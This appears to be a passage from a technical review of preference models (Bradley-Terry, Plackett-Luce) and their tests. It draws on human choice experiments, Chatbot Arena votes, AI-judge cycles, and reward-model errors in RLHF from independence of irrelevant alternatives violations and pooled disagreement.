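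Tversky used a likelihood-ratio test to see whether each participant violated weak transitivity, and concluded that five did. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that the ordinary chi-square distribution doesn't apply to this test, because weak transitivity is a set of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the analysis in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues used a more accurate method in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) and found three.

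Regenwetter and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that a cycle in someone's choice frequencies doesn't show that the person ever had cyclical preferences. They imagine an academic who always meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her rankings of the places are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over time she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although she has a perfectly ordinary ranking on every single day. (Pooling three people with those rankings would give the same frequencies.)

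If every choice comes from some ranking, the frequencies must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The academic's frequencies add up to exactly 1, so she passes. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% would get 1.1 and fail, even though those majorities don't form a cycle.

Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of these inequalities, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a clearly significant violation for only one of them (p = 0.01) and a borderline one for another. They then ran their own experiment on 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles and 20 choices per pair. Two of the 54 datasets, both from the same person, showed significant violations, which is about as many as chance would produce.

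This is decent evidence that most people's choices are compatible with changing rankings, but it doesn't support Bradley-Terry, which needs one fixed score per item. Participant 1, whose Bradley-Terry statistic was 51, still passes the triangle test (p = 0.34).

Ranyard and colleagues think some of the cycles are real. They reanalysed Tversky's data and four repetitions of the experiment, with 116 participants in total. In their main model, the log-odds of taking the bigger prize change linearly with the number of steps between two gambles. For participant 1, the modelled chance of taking the bigger prize is 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for gambles one, two, three and four steps apart. Models that violate weak transitivity fitted best for 34 of the 116 people. The share was similar, 24 of 77, in the three experiments that hadn't screened participants.

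People's other choices also partly predicted who would show cycles. A model with cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 people whose other choices had pointed to a cycle, and for 4 of the 31 whose other choices hadn't. If the cycles were random slips, they shouldn't be this predictable. However, *Risky decision making* reports that several later attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed.

These results don't show how often cycles occur in ordinary choices, because the researchers designed the gambles to provoke them. Tversky acknowledged this and showed that the design mattered. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart.

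Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around another mechanism, choosing whichever lottery is more likely to pay more, and found that a cycle can be the most common pattern. To illustrate, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. A pays more than B 5/9 of the time, B pays more than C 5/9 of the time, and C pays more than A 5/9 of the time. Anyone who chooses this way will therefore pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

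Annotators might have similar habits when they compare chatbot responses. For example, an annotator might ignore small differences in accuracy and choose the friendlier response, but choose the more accurate one when the difference is large. Measuring how common this is would require votes on chatbot responses.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, ran a likelihood-ratio test on a public dataset of 1.49 million Chatbot Arena battles between 129 chatbots, and on seven games: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone and Renju. It works like this:

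1. Split the battles randomly into two halves.
2. Use the first half to compute two extra numbers, or features, for each battle in the second half.
3. Fit Bradley-Terry to the second half, once with the features and once without them.
4. Compare the two fits.

If Bradley-Terry is right, features from an independent half of the data can't improve the fit more than chance would. These features improved the fit by more than chance on all eight datasets, with p = 0.001 on Arena.

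Tang, Wang and Jin needed two attempts to reject Bradley-Terry on Arena. They first used the two players' scores from the first half of the data as features, and the test didn't reject Bradley-Terry on Arena or Hearthstone. For those two datasets, they then switched to features from a small model that allows cycles. Correcting for the two attempts roughly doubles the p-value, but it is still only 0.002.

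The failure of the first features is only weak evidence for Bradley-Terry, because they are a poor test. The model can already reproduce any effect of the difference between the two old scores, so only their sum adds information. But the researchers had randomly swapped the order of the players, so the sum can't favour either side on average. The strong rejections on the other six datasets rely on the same features, so they are also hard to interpret. A further test, with ratings updated after every game, rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight datasets at the faster of two update speeds, but it would also do so if the players' skill had changed over time.

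With this many votes, even a very small error can be statistically significant. On Arena, the test half had about 750,000 battles, and the added features reduced the log loss by less than 0.0001 per battle. The features can detect only one pattern, so other departures from the one-score model could be larger.

Tang, Wang and Jin also compared how well different systems predict each battle before seeing its result. Elo updates one score per player. Elo2k gives each player several numbers, which lets it represent cycles. The pairwise method uses each pair's past win rate, starting from five imaginary wins for each side. The table shows the average log loss on three of the datasets. Always predicting 50% would give a log loss of 0.6931.

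| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise win rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis | 52 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Elo is based on a model that the test rejects, but it does slightly better on Arena than win rates that make no assumption about scores.

Each system's loss has two parts. One is the loss the model would have had with the best settings chosen in hindsight. The other, called regret, is the extra loss from having to learn those settings along the way. A flexible model has a lower loss in hindsight but more settings to learn. For 129 chatbots, Elo learns 129 scores, while the pairwise method learns up to 8,256 win rates. In tennis, most pairs of players have met rarely or never, so past win rates between them are nearly useless.

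Simulations support this account. Tang, Wang and Jin generated 100,000 games from preferences that don't follow Bradley-Terry. With 1,000 players, Elo predicted better than the more flexible systems, which had too few games to learn from. With 100 players, the flexible systems could predict better than Elo. The same thing happened with real Go games, where Elo2k did better once the researchers kept only the players with thousands of games.

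Scarce data can't be the main reason on Arena, which has by far the most battles per player. Tang, Wang and Jin call Arena a special case because Elo2k, which allows cycles, is hardly better there than Bradley-Terry, even when the best model of each kind is chosen in hindsight. Allowing cycles does help in Hearthstone, where the "players" are types of card deck.

A model can predict well on average and still rank players in the wrong order. In a made-up example with five players whose win rates satisfy strong transitivity, player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of their games. Yet with an uneven schedule and 10,000 simulated games, player 3 got the higher score, with a 90% interval of 4.18 to 4.68, compared with 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2. Tang, Wang and Jin computed these intervals by resampling the games, following Chatbot Arena's procedure. The intervals measure only sampling error, so they can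 be narrow even when the ranking is wrong.

### Why chatbot scores don't test response scores

A chatbot's win rate is an average over many prompts and responses, and averaging can create or hide departures from Bradley-Terry. Suppose people's votes on individual responses follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and half the prompts are about coding and half are casual chat. On coding, chatbot A's responses score four points higher than B's, and B's score the same as C's. On chat, A's score the same as B's, and B's score four points higher than C's. Overall, A beats B 74.1% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Bradley-Terry scores for whole chatbots would then predict that A beats C 89.1% of the time, but A actually wins 98.2% of the time because its responses score four points higher than C's on every prompt.

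One score per chatbot can also fit a leaderboard perfectly when one score per response fails. Suppose that on half the prompts people prefer A's response to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, each 70% of the time, and that on the other half these preferences are reversed. Every pair of chatbots then splits 50-50 overall, so equal scores fit the leaderboard perfectly. But they predict 50% for every pair of responses, when people actually choose one of the two 70% of the time. So neither the small error on Arena nor the rejection shows whether one score per response is enough for a reward model.

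A direct test needs at least three responses to the same prompt and votes on all three pairs. Counting how often the votes form a cycle isn't enough, because cycles occur even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. With choice frequencies of 73.1%, 73.1% and 88.1%, for example, one independent vote on each pair gives a cycle 12.7% of the time. In a study by Regenwetter and colleagues, one student with 49 cyclical triples out of 200 passed their test perfectly, while another with 29 failed it.

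The direction of the cycles is more informative. Write a, b and c for the exponentials of the three scores. The probability that single votes go to A over B, B over C and C over A is

abc / ((a + b)(b + c)(c + a))

and the probability of the reverse cycle is exactly the same. Under Bradley-Terry, cycles in the two directions are therefore equally likely, whatever the scores are. An analyst can label the longest response A, the middle one B and the shortest C for every prompt, collect one vote per pair from different people, and check whether the cycles split evenly. If the true frequencies were 73.1%, 73.1% and 80% with those labels, 65% of the cycles would go one way. About 270 prompts, or 820 votes, would put that two standard errors from an even split. The analyst has to choose the labelling rule before seeing the votes, and the test misses departures that run in different directions on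 different prompts.

### Showing that preferences are transitive

A test may fail to reject transitivity because there are too few votes. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 55% of the time. With 20 votes on each pair, the standard error of each percentage is about 11 points, so the votes will seldom look much different from those produced by a ranking.

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the starting assumption, presuming that weak transitivity fails somewhere unless the votes give enough evidence against that. For every set of three items and both directions of a cycle, the test measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest ones that would allow the cycle. Each pair whose frequency has to move to 50% adds 2n times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its observed frequency and 50%, where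 n is the number of votes on that pair. If the smallest distance for any cycle is greater than 4.23, the test concludes, at the 5% level, that weak transitivity holds.

Suppose the observed frequencies for A over B, B over C and A over C are 73.1%, 73.1% and 88.1%. Of the changes that would allow a cycle, moving both 73.1% figures to 50% gives the smallest test statistic, 0.44n, where n is the number of votes on each pair. Ten votes on each pair are therefore enough to pass the threshold of 4.23. If all three frequencies are 55%, moving only A over C to 50% allows a cycle and gives a statistic of 0.01n, so the test needs about 420 votes on each pair.

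The threshold of 4.23 stays the same however many items there are, but the cycle that best fits the votes gets harder to rule out. With 129 chatbots there are 349,504 sets of three, and one evenly matched set can prevent the test from ruling out cycles. The test also needs the same number of votes on every pair, which Arena doesn't have. Toyoda has tried it only on simulated data.

Passing the weak transitivity test would justify a ranking but not Bradley-Terry probabilities. Frequencies of 80% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for A over C would also pass, and they don't fit Bradley-Terry. To test the probabilities, an analyst can put a confidence interval on the difference between the log-odds of A over C and the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs. If the whole interval lies within 0.2 of zero, a prediction of 88% is off by about two points at most. Getting such an interval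 takes roughly 1,900 votes on each pair, even if the measured difference is exactly zero.

### Cycles in AI judges' choices

Language models can produce thousands of repeated judgements cheaply, so they are much easier to test for cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city is bigger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording of the prompt and showed each pair in both orders.

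Researchers measured how far each language model's choices fell short of strong transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single score per item and a flexible link function. The models' shortfall was too large to be explained by chance in nearly every case, and it remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

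Chawla and colleagues suggest that such models switch between several consistent rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices more accurately than one ranking did. This is better evidence of switching than violations of strong transitivity, which the typo example produces with a single ranking. But the results varied a lot. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking on three of the tasks and the equivalent of about three on jokes.

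These results don't show how often people's preferences form cycles. Two of the tasks have correct answers, so a cycle in either one must include at least one mistake. The results still matter to developers who use AI judges to label training data, because a reward model with one score per response can't reproduce the judge's choice frequencies.

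## Testing choices among three or more responses

The Plackett-Luce model has two assumptions that can't be tested with pairwise choices. The first, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is that adding or removing other responses doesn't change the odds of choosing A over B. The second is that a ranking is a series of independent first choices, so someone's first choice doesn't help predict how they will order the rest.

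### Two long answers and a short one

The best-known objection to IIA comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's 1959 book. His point also applies to chatbots. Suppose half of all readers want a short answer and half want a long one, and they choose among one short answer and two nearly identical long ones. Readers who want a long answer pick one of the two at random.

Every pair then splits 50-50. Bradley-Terry fits all three pairs perfectly by giving the answers equal scores, and with those scores Plackett-Luce predicts that each answer will be chosen first a third of the time. But half the readers still want the short answer, so the actual shares are 50% for the short answer and 25% for each long one. Adding the second long answer raises the odds of choosing the short answer over the first long one from 1:1 to 2:1.

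Plackett-Luce's probabilities are further off for full rankings. Anyone who puts one long answer first will put the other second, so the short answer never comes in the middle. The four rankings with the short answer first or last each occur 25% of the time, but Plackett-Luce gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 16.7%. The second choice depends on the first because the first shows whether the reader prefers long or short answers.

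The problem also arises when readers are less rigid. Suppose each reader follows Plackett-Luce exactly, but half score the short answer three points above each long one and the other half score it three points below. Every pair still splits 50-50 overall, but 46.7% of readers choose the short answer first.

To test IIA directly, an analyst can show some people the short answer and one long answer, show others those two plus the other long answer, and compare the odds between the first two across the groups. In the original example, about 85 votes in each group would put the change two standard errors from zero. If people have already ranked all three answers, their second choices provide another check. Among those who rank the first long answer top, Plackett-Luce predicts that half will rank the short answer second, but in the example none do.

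### How added options change people's choices

Psychologists call Debreu's pattern a similarity effect, in which a new option takes votes mainly from the option it resembles. The attraction effect is the opposite of this. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, studied the effect of adding a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the two existing options (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor). Hardly anyone should choose the decoy, yet its presence can raise the target's share.

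This is a more serious problem for the theory. In a random utility model, the option with the highest total among three also has the highest total in any pair that includes it. Adding an option can therefore never raise another's share, a condition called regularity. The choices of Debreu's readers satisfy it, and a model with correlated noise or several types of reader can describe them. An attraction effect that raises the target's share violates regularity, which rules out those models too, unless the scores change with the list of options.

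*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) argues that the effect mostly appears when a number describes every feature of every option. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, the target. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the target in both chance and prize. Adding the decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28% when the chances were shown as numbers, but only from 24% to 26% when they were shown as shaded areas on a wheel. In a second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, the target's share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

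They also ran 19 studies with things people could see, taste or recognise, such as fruit, hotel rooms and films, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a watered-down grape. Adding the diluted version cut the share choosing regular grape from 53% to 39%.

IIA can fail even without an attraction effect. Under IIA, a decoy draws choices from the target and the competitor in proportion to their shares, so the target's share should fall a little. In the hotel study, 70% chose the target without the decoy. With it, 13% chose the decoy, 67% the target and 20% the competitor. Plackett-Luce would have predicted 61% for the target instead of 67%, because the target's odds against the competitor rose from 2.3 to 3.4 when they should have stayed the same. With 129 participants, chance could easily explain the difference.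 Across the 19 studies, the target did better than Plackett-Luce predicts in seven and worse in twelve, with no consistent direction.

Evidence about relative shares is therefore more relevant. In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac pooled 29,538 observations from 23 papers on attraction, similarity and compromise effects. (In a compromise effect, an option gains when a new one makes it the middle choice.) All three effects reliably changed the relative shares of the existing options, which violates IIA. But researchers usually choose options to produce these effects, so we can't infer from the pooled result how large the violations are in everyday choices.

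Context effects may be small. Devine et al. (2025) looked for attraction effects in 3.6 million wine purchases at British grocery stores and found a change in preference of roughly 1%. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes context effects in general as widespread but fragile, since they can vanish or reverse when conditions change.

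Similarity is probably a bigger problem for reward models than attraction, because chatbot answers are more like Frederick's drinks and films than a table of numbers, and several samples from one chatbot often have nearly the same content. This is a guess based on other kinds of choice, and the two-list test above would check it on actual responses.

### How much data a test of IIA needs

The change in Debreu's example is easy to detect because the odds double. If adding a response changed the odds between two others by only 10%, the same test would need about 4,400 votes on each list. Luce made a similar rough calculation and got a number in the thousands.

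Testing IIA in general is far harder, because a violation could occur on any list. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of votes any test needs to avoid large errors in the worst case. If d is the total length of all the lists on which IIA is supposed to hold, that number grows at least in proportion to √d, apart from factors that grow more slowly. It also grows with the inverse square of the violation's size, so catching a violation half as large takes four times as many votes.

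For all possible lists drawn from n responses, d is about n × 2^(n−1). With 10 responses √d is about 72, with 20 it is about 3,200, and with 30 it is about 127,000. √d describes how the number of votes needed grows, not the number itself, but it grows too fast for anyone ever to certify IIA for a large set of responses. Seshadri and Ugander add that in simulations, the standard tests in economics, which date from 1977 onwards, have often rejected IIA on data that obey it and failed to reject it on data that don't.

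The bound is much lower if the analyst needs to test only some lists. A developer who shows annotators only lists of four, for example, can ignore violations on lists of seventeen. For pairs alone, d is n(n − 1), so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses. On pairs, IIA means only that some set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them all. When there are very few votes, Seshadri and Ugander suggest comparing pairs around a single loop: A with B, B with C, and so on back to A. Their bound then doesn't grow with the number of responses, although a lower bound can't guarantee that a good test exists.

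### Training on pairs, first choices or whole rankings

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies an algorithm that repeatedly picks a list of responses to find a near-best one. If people's choices follow Plackett-Luce, longer lists hardly reduce the number of rounds needed in the worst case when people name only their favourite, but having them rank their top m can reduce it by a factor of about m. This gives developers a good reason to show annotators more than two responses and ask for a ranking.

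A developer with such data can train on all the pairs in each ranking, as the InstructGPT team did, on first choices alone, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or on the whole ranking, using the Plackett-Luce formula. If people's choices follow Plackett-Luce, all three methods converge to the same scores as the data grow. If they don't, the methods can even give the highest score to different responses.

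The table shows what each would learn from unlimited data in Debreu's example.

| Trained on | Short answer is first of three | Short answer beats one long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choices | 50% | 66.7% |
| All pairs in each ranking | 33.3% | 50% |
| Whole rankings | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| People's actual choices | 50% | 50% |

Training on first choices puts the short answer's score 0.69 points above the long answers' scores, while training on whole rankings puts it 0.25 points below. The short answer falls behind in the second case, even though it is the most common first choice and ties in every pair, because the Plackett-Luce loss also counts second choices. Whenever one long answer is ranked first, the other is ranked second, which lowers the short answer's fitted score.

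Training on all pairs, as InstructGPT does, predicts the pairwise choice rates correctly here because it fits only how often one response ranks above another. This doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is an advantage when the reward model is used to compare two responses. However, the method still can't predict the first choice from three.

Splitting the data into pairs doesn't help if annotators name only a favourite. The usual method, rank breaking, counts the favourite as the winner against every other response on the list. Saha and Gopalan prove that under Plackett-Luce, among the lists where either A or B wins, A's share of wins converges on its Bradley-Terry probability against B, but they note that the proof relies on IIA. In Debreu's example, the short answer wins 50% of the time and the first long one 25%, so rank breaking gives the short answer a 66.7%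 chance against a long answer, the same error as before.

### How lists can reverse a majority

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that such errors can make a chatbot give most people the answer they don't want. Suppose we change the example so that 60% of readers want a long answer and 40% want a short one, and the list has two long answers and one short one. Each long answer gets 30% of first choices and the short one gets 40%. A reward model trained on these choices scores the short answer log(4/3), or 0.29 points, higher than each long one. It therefore predicts that 57% of readers would choose the short answer over a long one, but only 40% would. A reward model trained on pairs would correctly score the long answers 0.41 points higher than the short one.

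A small reward gap in the wrong direction can have a large effect after reinforcement learning. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, a chatbot that wrote long answers 80% of the time before training would write them only 18% of the time at the optimum for these rewards.

Xu and colleagues work out when the reversal occurs. Suppose a chatbot fills each list with k independent answers, and each is of the majority's preferred kind with probability z. On lists that contain both kinds, the majority's kind makes up an average share of

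F = (z − z^k) / (1 − z^k − (1 − z)^k)

If the share of people who prefer that kind is below F, the reward model scores the other kind higher. With z at 80%, F is 50% for pairs, 60% for lists of three and 66% for lists of four. The kind preferred by a 65% majority would therefore score higher with pairs but lower with lists of four. This reversal becomes more likely the more often the chatbot writes what most people want, because the popular answers divide the majority's choices among themselves.

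They prove that both RLHF and DPO then end up producing only the less popular kind. The result is this extreme partly because, in their set-up, the penalty for drifting from the original model becomes negligible as the data grow. They also assume that people like all answers of their preferred kind equally and that the reward model gives all answers of the same kind the same score. Real preferences vary more than this, so the proof shows a direction of error but not its likely size.

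Their experiment used a real language model and simulated annotators. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote mostly concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The researchers made two training sets of 800 lists each. Each list in the first set had one answer from each model, and each list in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both sets, the simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

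The reward model trained on pairs agreed with about 70% of choices on new pairs. The one trained on lists of four agreed with fewer than 50%, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This is expected, because the one GPT-3.5 answer on each list gets about 30% of first choices and each of the three GPT-4 answers gets about 23%, so the fitted model gives the GPT-3.5 answer a 56% chance of being chosen over a GPT-4 answer in a pair. If every list had two answers from each model, each GPT-3.5 answer would get 15% of first choices and each GPT-4 answer 35%, and the same method would recover the correct 70% chance for the GPT-4 answer, so the error depends on the make-up of the lists as well as their length.

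The experiment is good evidence that a large reward model's flexibility doesn't let it avoid the problem. It is weak evidence about people, because the simulated annotators were designed with two fixed tastes and the reported results come from a single prompt (others gave similar results, according to the paper). Xu and colleagues suggest converting list choices into pairs as a possible remedy. As the rank-breaking example shows, this requires full rankings, or at least more information than which response was the favourite.

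Inclusive learning, one of the methods Xu and colleagues examine, fails even when people choose between only two responses. It trains a chatbot to reflect the diversity of people's preferences by using the log-probability of each answer as its score. Suppose 60% of people prefer any of 10 short answers to any of 100 long ones. To match these choices, the chatbot must make each short answer 1.5 times as likely as each long one. The short answers then have a total weight of 15 against 100 for the long ones, so the chatbot writes a short answer 13% of the time instead of 60%, even though it matches every pair probability. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers because there are usually more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

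### Calibration for pairs, first choices and rankings

How well a model predicts pairs, then, may say little about how well it predicts lists. Thies and colleagues turn this into separate definitions of calibration:

- Sub-k calibration concerns the order of k chosen items, wherever they fall in the ranking. With k = 2, it covers ordinary pairs.
- Top-k calibration concerns which items take the first k places, and in what order. With k = 1, it covers first choices.
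- Full-rank calibration concerns complete rankings. Among all cases where the model predicts the same distribution over rankings, each ranking must occur as often as predicted.

Full-rank calibration guarantees the other two, but neither of them guarantees full-rank calibration. Calibration for pairs doesn't guarantee calibration for first choices, or the reverse. (If a model gets all but the last place right, it is calibrated for complete rankings, because only one item is left.)

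Their example for pairs has three items, and all six rankings are equally common, at 16.7% each. A model gives 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 a probability of 33.3% each and the other four rankings 8.3% each. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair but gets the probability of every ranking wrong. This model isn't Plackett-Luce, but swapping the true and predicted frequencies gives a case where Plackett-Luce fails. Suppose the items are a short, a medium and a long response, and two thirds of people rank them by length, split equally between shortest first and longest first. Plackett-Luce with equal scores gets every pair right, but it predicts that the medium response will come first 33.3% of the time, when the true figure is 16.7%.

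A second example has the opposite problem, in that the model predicts first choices correctly but pairwise choices incorrectly. The six rankings are again equally common, but the model gives 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2 a probability of one third each. Each item therefore comes first a third of the time, which is correct. But the model also predicts 66.7% each for 1 over 2, 1 over 3 and 2 over 3, when the true rate is 50%.

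A weaker definition, rankwise calibration, pools all cases where the model gives a particular ranking the same probability. Errors on different cases can then cancel, as they do within a bin on a reliability curve. In one example from the paper, a model meets this definition across two cases combined, even though in one of them it gives an item a 50% chance of coming first when the true chance is 33.3%.

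Thies and colleagues tested several methods on 602 people's rankings of 15 films, based on their star ratings, and 170 people's rankings of six German political parties. Plackett-Luce was generally poorly calibrated on both sets, as was the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse. The best method for pairs trained a separate classifier for each pair and then rescaled its probabilities.

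The researchers also fitted a single score per item to those pair probabilities. The result was poorly calibrated, even though the pair probabilities were well calibrated. This suggests that much of the error came from using one set of scores to fit all the pairs, though separately trained classifiers can also contradict one another by chance. Overfitting may have added to the error in the direct Plackett-Luce models, which were neural networks trained for 50 epochs on data from a few hundred people at most.

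Longer rankings are hard to check. Fifteen films can be ranked in about 1.3 trillion ways, and the data contain 260 of those rankings. The predicted probabilities are so small that the expected calibration error is close to zero whether or not the model is good. Thies and colleagues keep only the most common rankings, which make up 95% of the data, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. They recommend checking pairs first and moving on to triples only if the error is acceptable. If the error on pairs is above about 10%, they recommend stopping, since a model that clearly fails on pairs can't be calibrated on full rankings.

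They applied the first-choice check to reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four rewards into Plackett-Luce first-choice probabilities, sorted the four predictions for every prompt into ten bins, and compared each bin's average prediction with its share of correct responses. The appendix prints the formula with the raw rewards instead of their exponentials, presumably by mistake, since rewards can be negative. They left out the benchmark's category for prompts with several correct answers and two reward models whose outputs aren't Plackett-Luce scores.

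Better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for a category that tests whether responses stay on topic, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance are matters of degree, while one small mistake can make a mathematical answer wrong. Part of the overall link is expected. If several overconfident models all assign a probability of about 95% to the response they score highest, the models that are right more often will have a smaller calibration error.

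The labels in RewardBench 2, like those in the benchmarks discussed earlier, show which response is correct, not how many people would choose it. A low calibration error on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a reward model's probabilities match how often people choose each response.

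## Separating disagreement between people from noise

In Debreu's example, disagreement about length makes people's combined choices violate Plackett-Luce, but their pairwise choices still fit Bradley-Terry. Disagreement can also make combined choices violate Bradley-Terry, even if each person follows it exactly.

Suppose half of a population scores answer A four points above B and B four points above C, while the other half is indifferent among all three. The first half chooses A over B 98.2% of the time and the other half does so 50% of the time, so A wins 74.1% of the votes. B beats C equally often. From these figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 89.1% of the time. The true figure is 75.0%, because the first half already chose A over B almost every time and can barely favor A more against C, while the other half still splits evenly.

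A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on the three pairs predicts 67.7%, 67.7% and 81.4%, each 6.4 percentage points off the true frequency. The true frequencies satisfy even strong transitivity, so only a test of the log-odds would reveal this misfit.

Careless voting could produce exactly the same frequencies. If everyone had the four-point gaps but clicked at random on half of their votes, A would again beat B 74.1% of the time and beat C 75.0%. As with the groups of annotators compared earlier, we couldn't tell the two populations apart by collecting more anonymous votes on the same pairs.

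### Majority cycles

Pooling can also produce a cycle from people who are each consistent. This happens when a population is split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the same three that the academic held on different days. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents this case as the Condorcet paradox.

The cycle remains if people's choices are noisy. If each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which neighbouring answers in their ranking score two points apart, each majority shrinks from 66.7% to 59.3%. As with the earlier cycle, a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair predicts 50% for every pair.

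How often majority cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are related. Three people who rank three answers at random produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But a single cycle among hundreds of answers is enough to count, and people who mostly agree produce fewer cycles. If each person has an ideal length and, between two answers that are both too short or both too long, always prefers the one closer to that ideal, majorities can't cycle, though Bradley-Terry can still get the choice frequencies wrong.

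### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a single set of scores represents when votes depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects the votes but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if all pairs get equally many votes, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, the average share of votes an answer wins against the others.

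Maximum likelihood sets the scores so that each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total. All answers are compared against the same set, so an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins. The answer with the most actual wins therefore gets the highest score.

The Borda order can differ from the order of the average scores. In this example, every individual follows Bradley-Terry:

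| Answer | Score for 60% of people | Score for 40% of people | Average score | Average share of votes won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 0 | 12 | 60% |
| B | 5 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 20% |

A has the highest average score, and 60% of people choose it over B and over C. But B comes first in the Borda count because it is chosen over C 99% of the time. The fitted model gives A a 43% chance of being chosen over B, compared with the true figure of 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher average score, as it does here.

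They also show that, if people always choose the answer they like better, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. A's 20 points therefore count no more than any other first place. The two orders agree if people's scores for each answer are spread around its average in the same way, independently of their scores for the other answers. That condition fails here because people disagree much more about A than about B.

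With only two answers, the Borda count picks the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users score an answer one point lower if it mentions the grant, and the other 20% score it six points higher. Mentioning the grant raises the average score by 0.4 points, but the answer that mentions it wins only 41.5% of the votes, so the fitted model scores it 0.34 points below the other answer.

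The average isn't automatically the better target. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores measures preference relative to noise, so averaging gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they have more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* defends the average because each group's scores have an arbitrary zero point. It proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores ranks the options in an order that doesn't depend on where those zeros are set.

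### How the Borda order depends on the data

If some answers appear more often than others, the Borda count becomes a weighted average. In the table's example, B leads only because it beats C so often. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than about a fifth of the sampled answers, A comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tested for this effect on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It estimated scores for the options from the survey responses, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. Some choice of sampling weights changed the Borda order on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the sampling weight was enough to change the order. This is evidence that real disagreement can be large enough to affect rankings, but the surveys contain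 no pairwise votes, so the result also relies on the assumed model of how people choose.

Voters can manipulate the Borda count too. If A's supporters in the table vote for C over B, against their own preference, B's average share falls from 70% to 40% and A comes first. The votes would then not reflect what people prefer, even if the model's probabilities matched every voting frequency.

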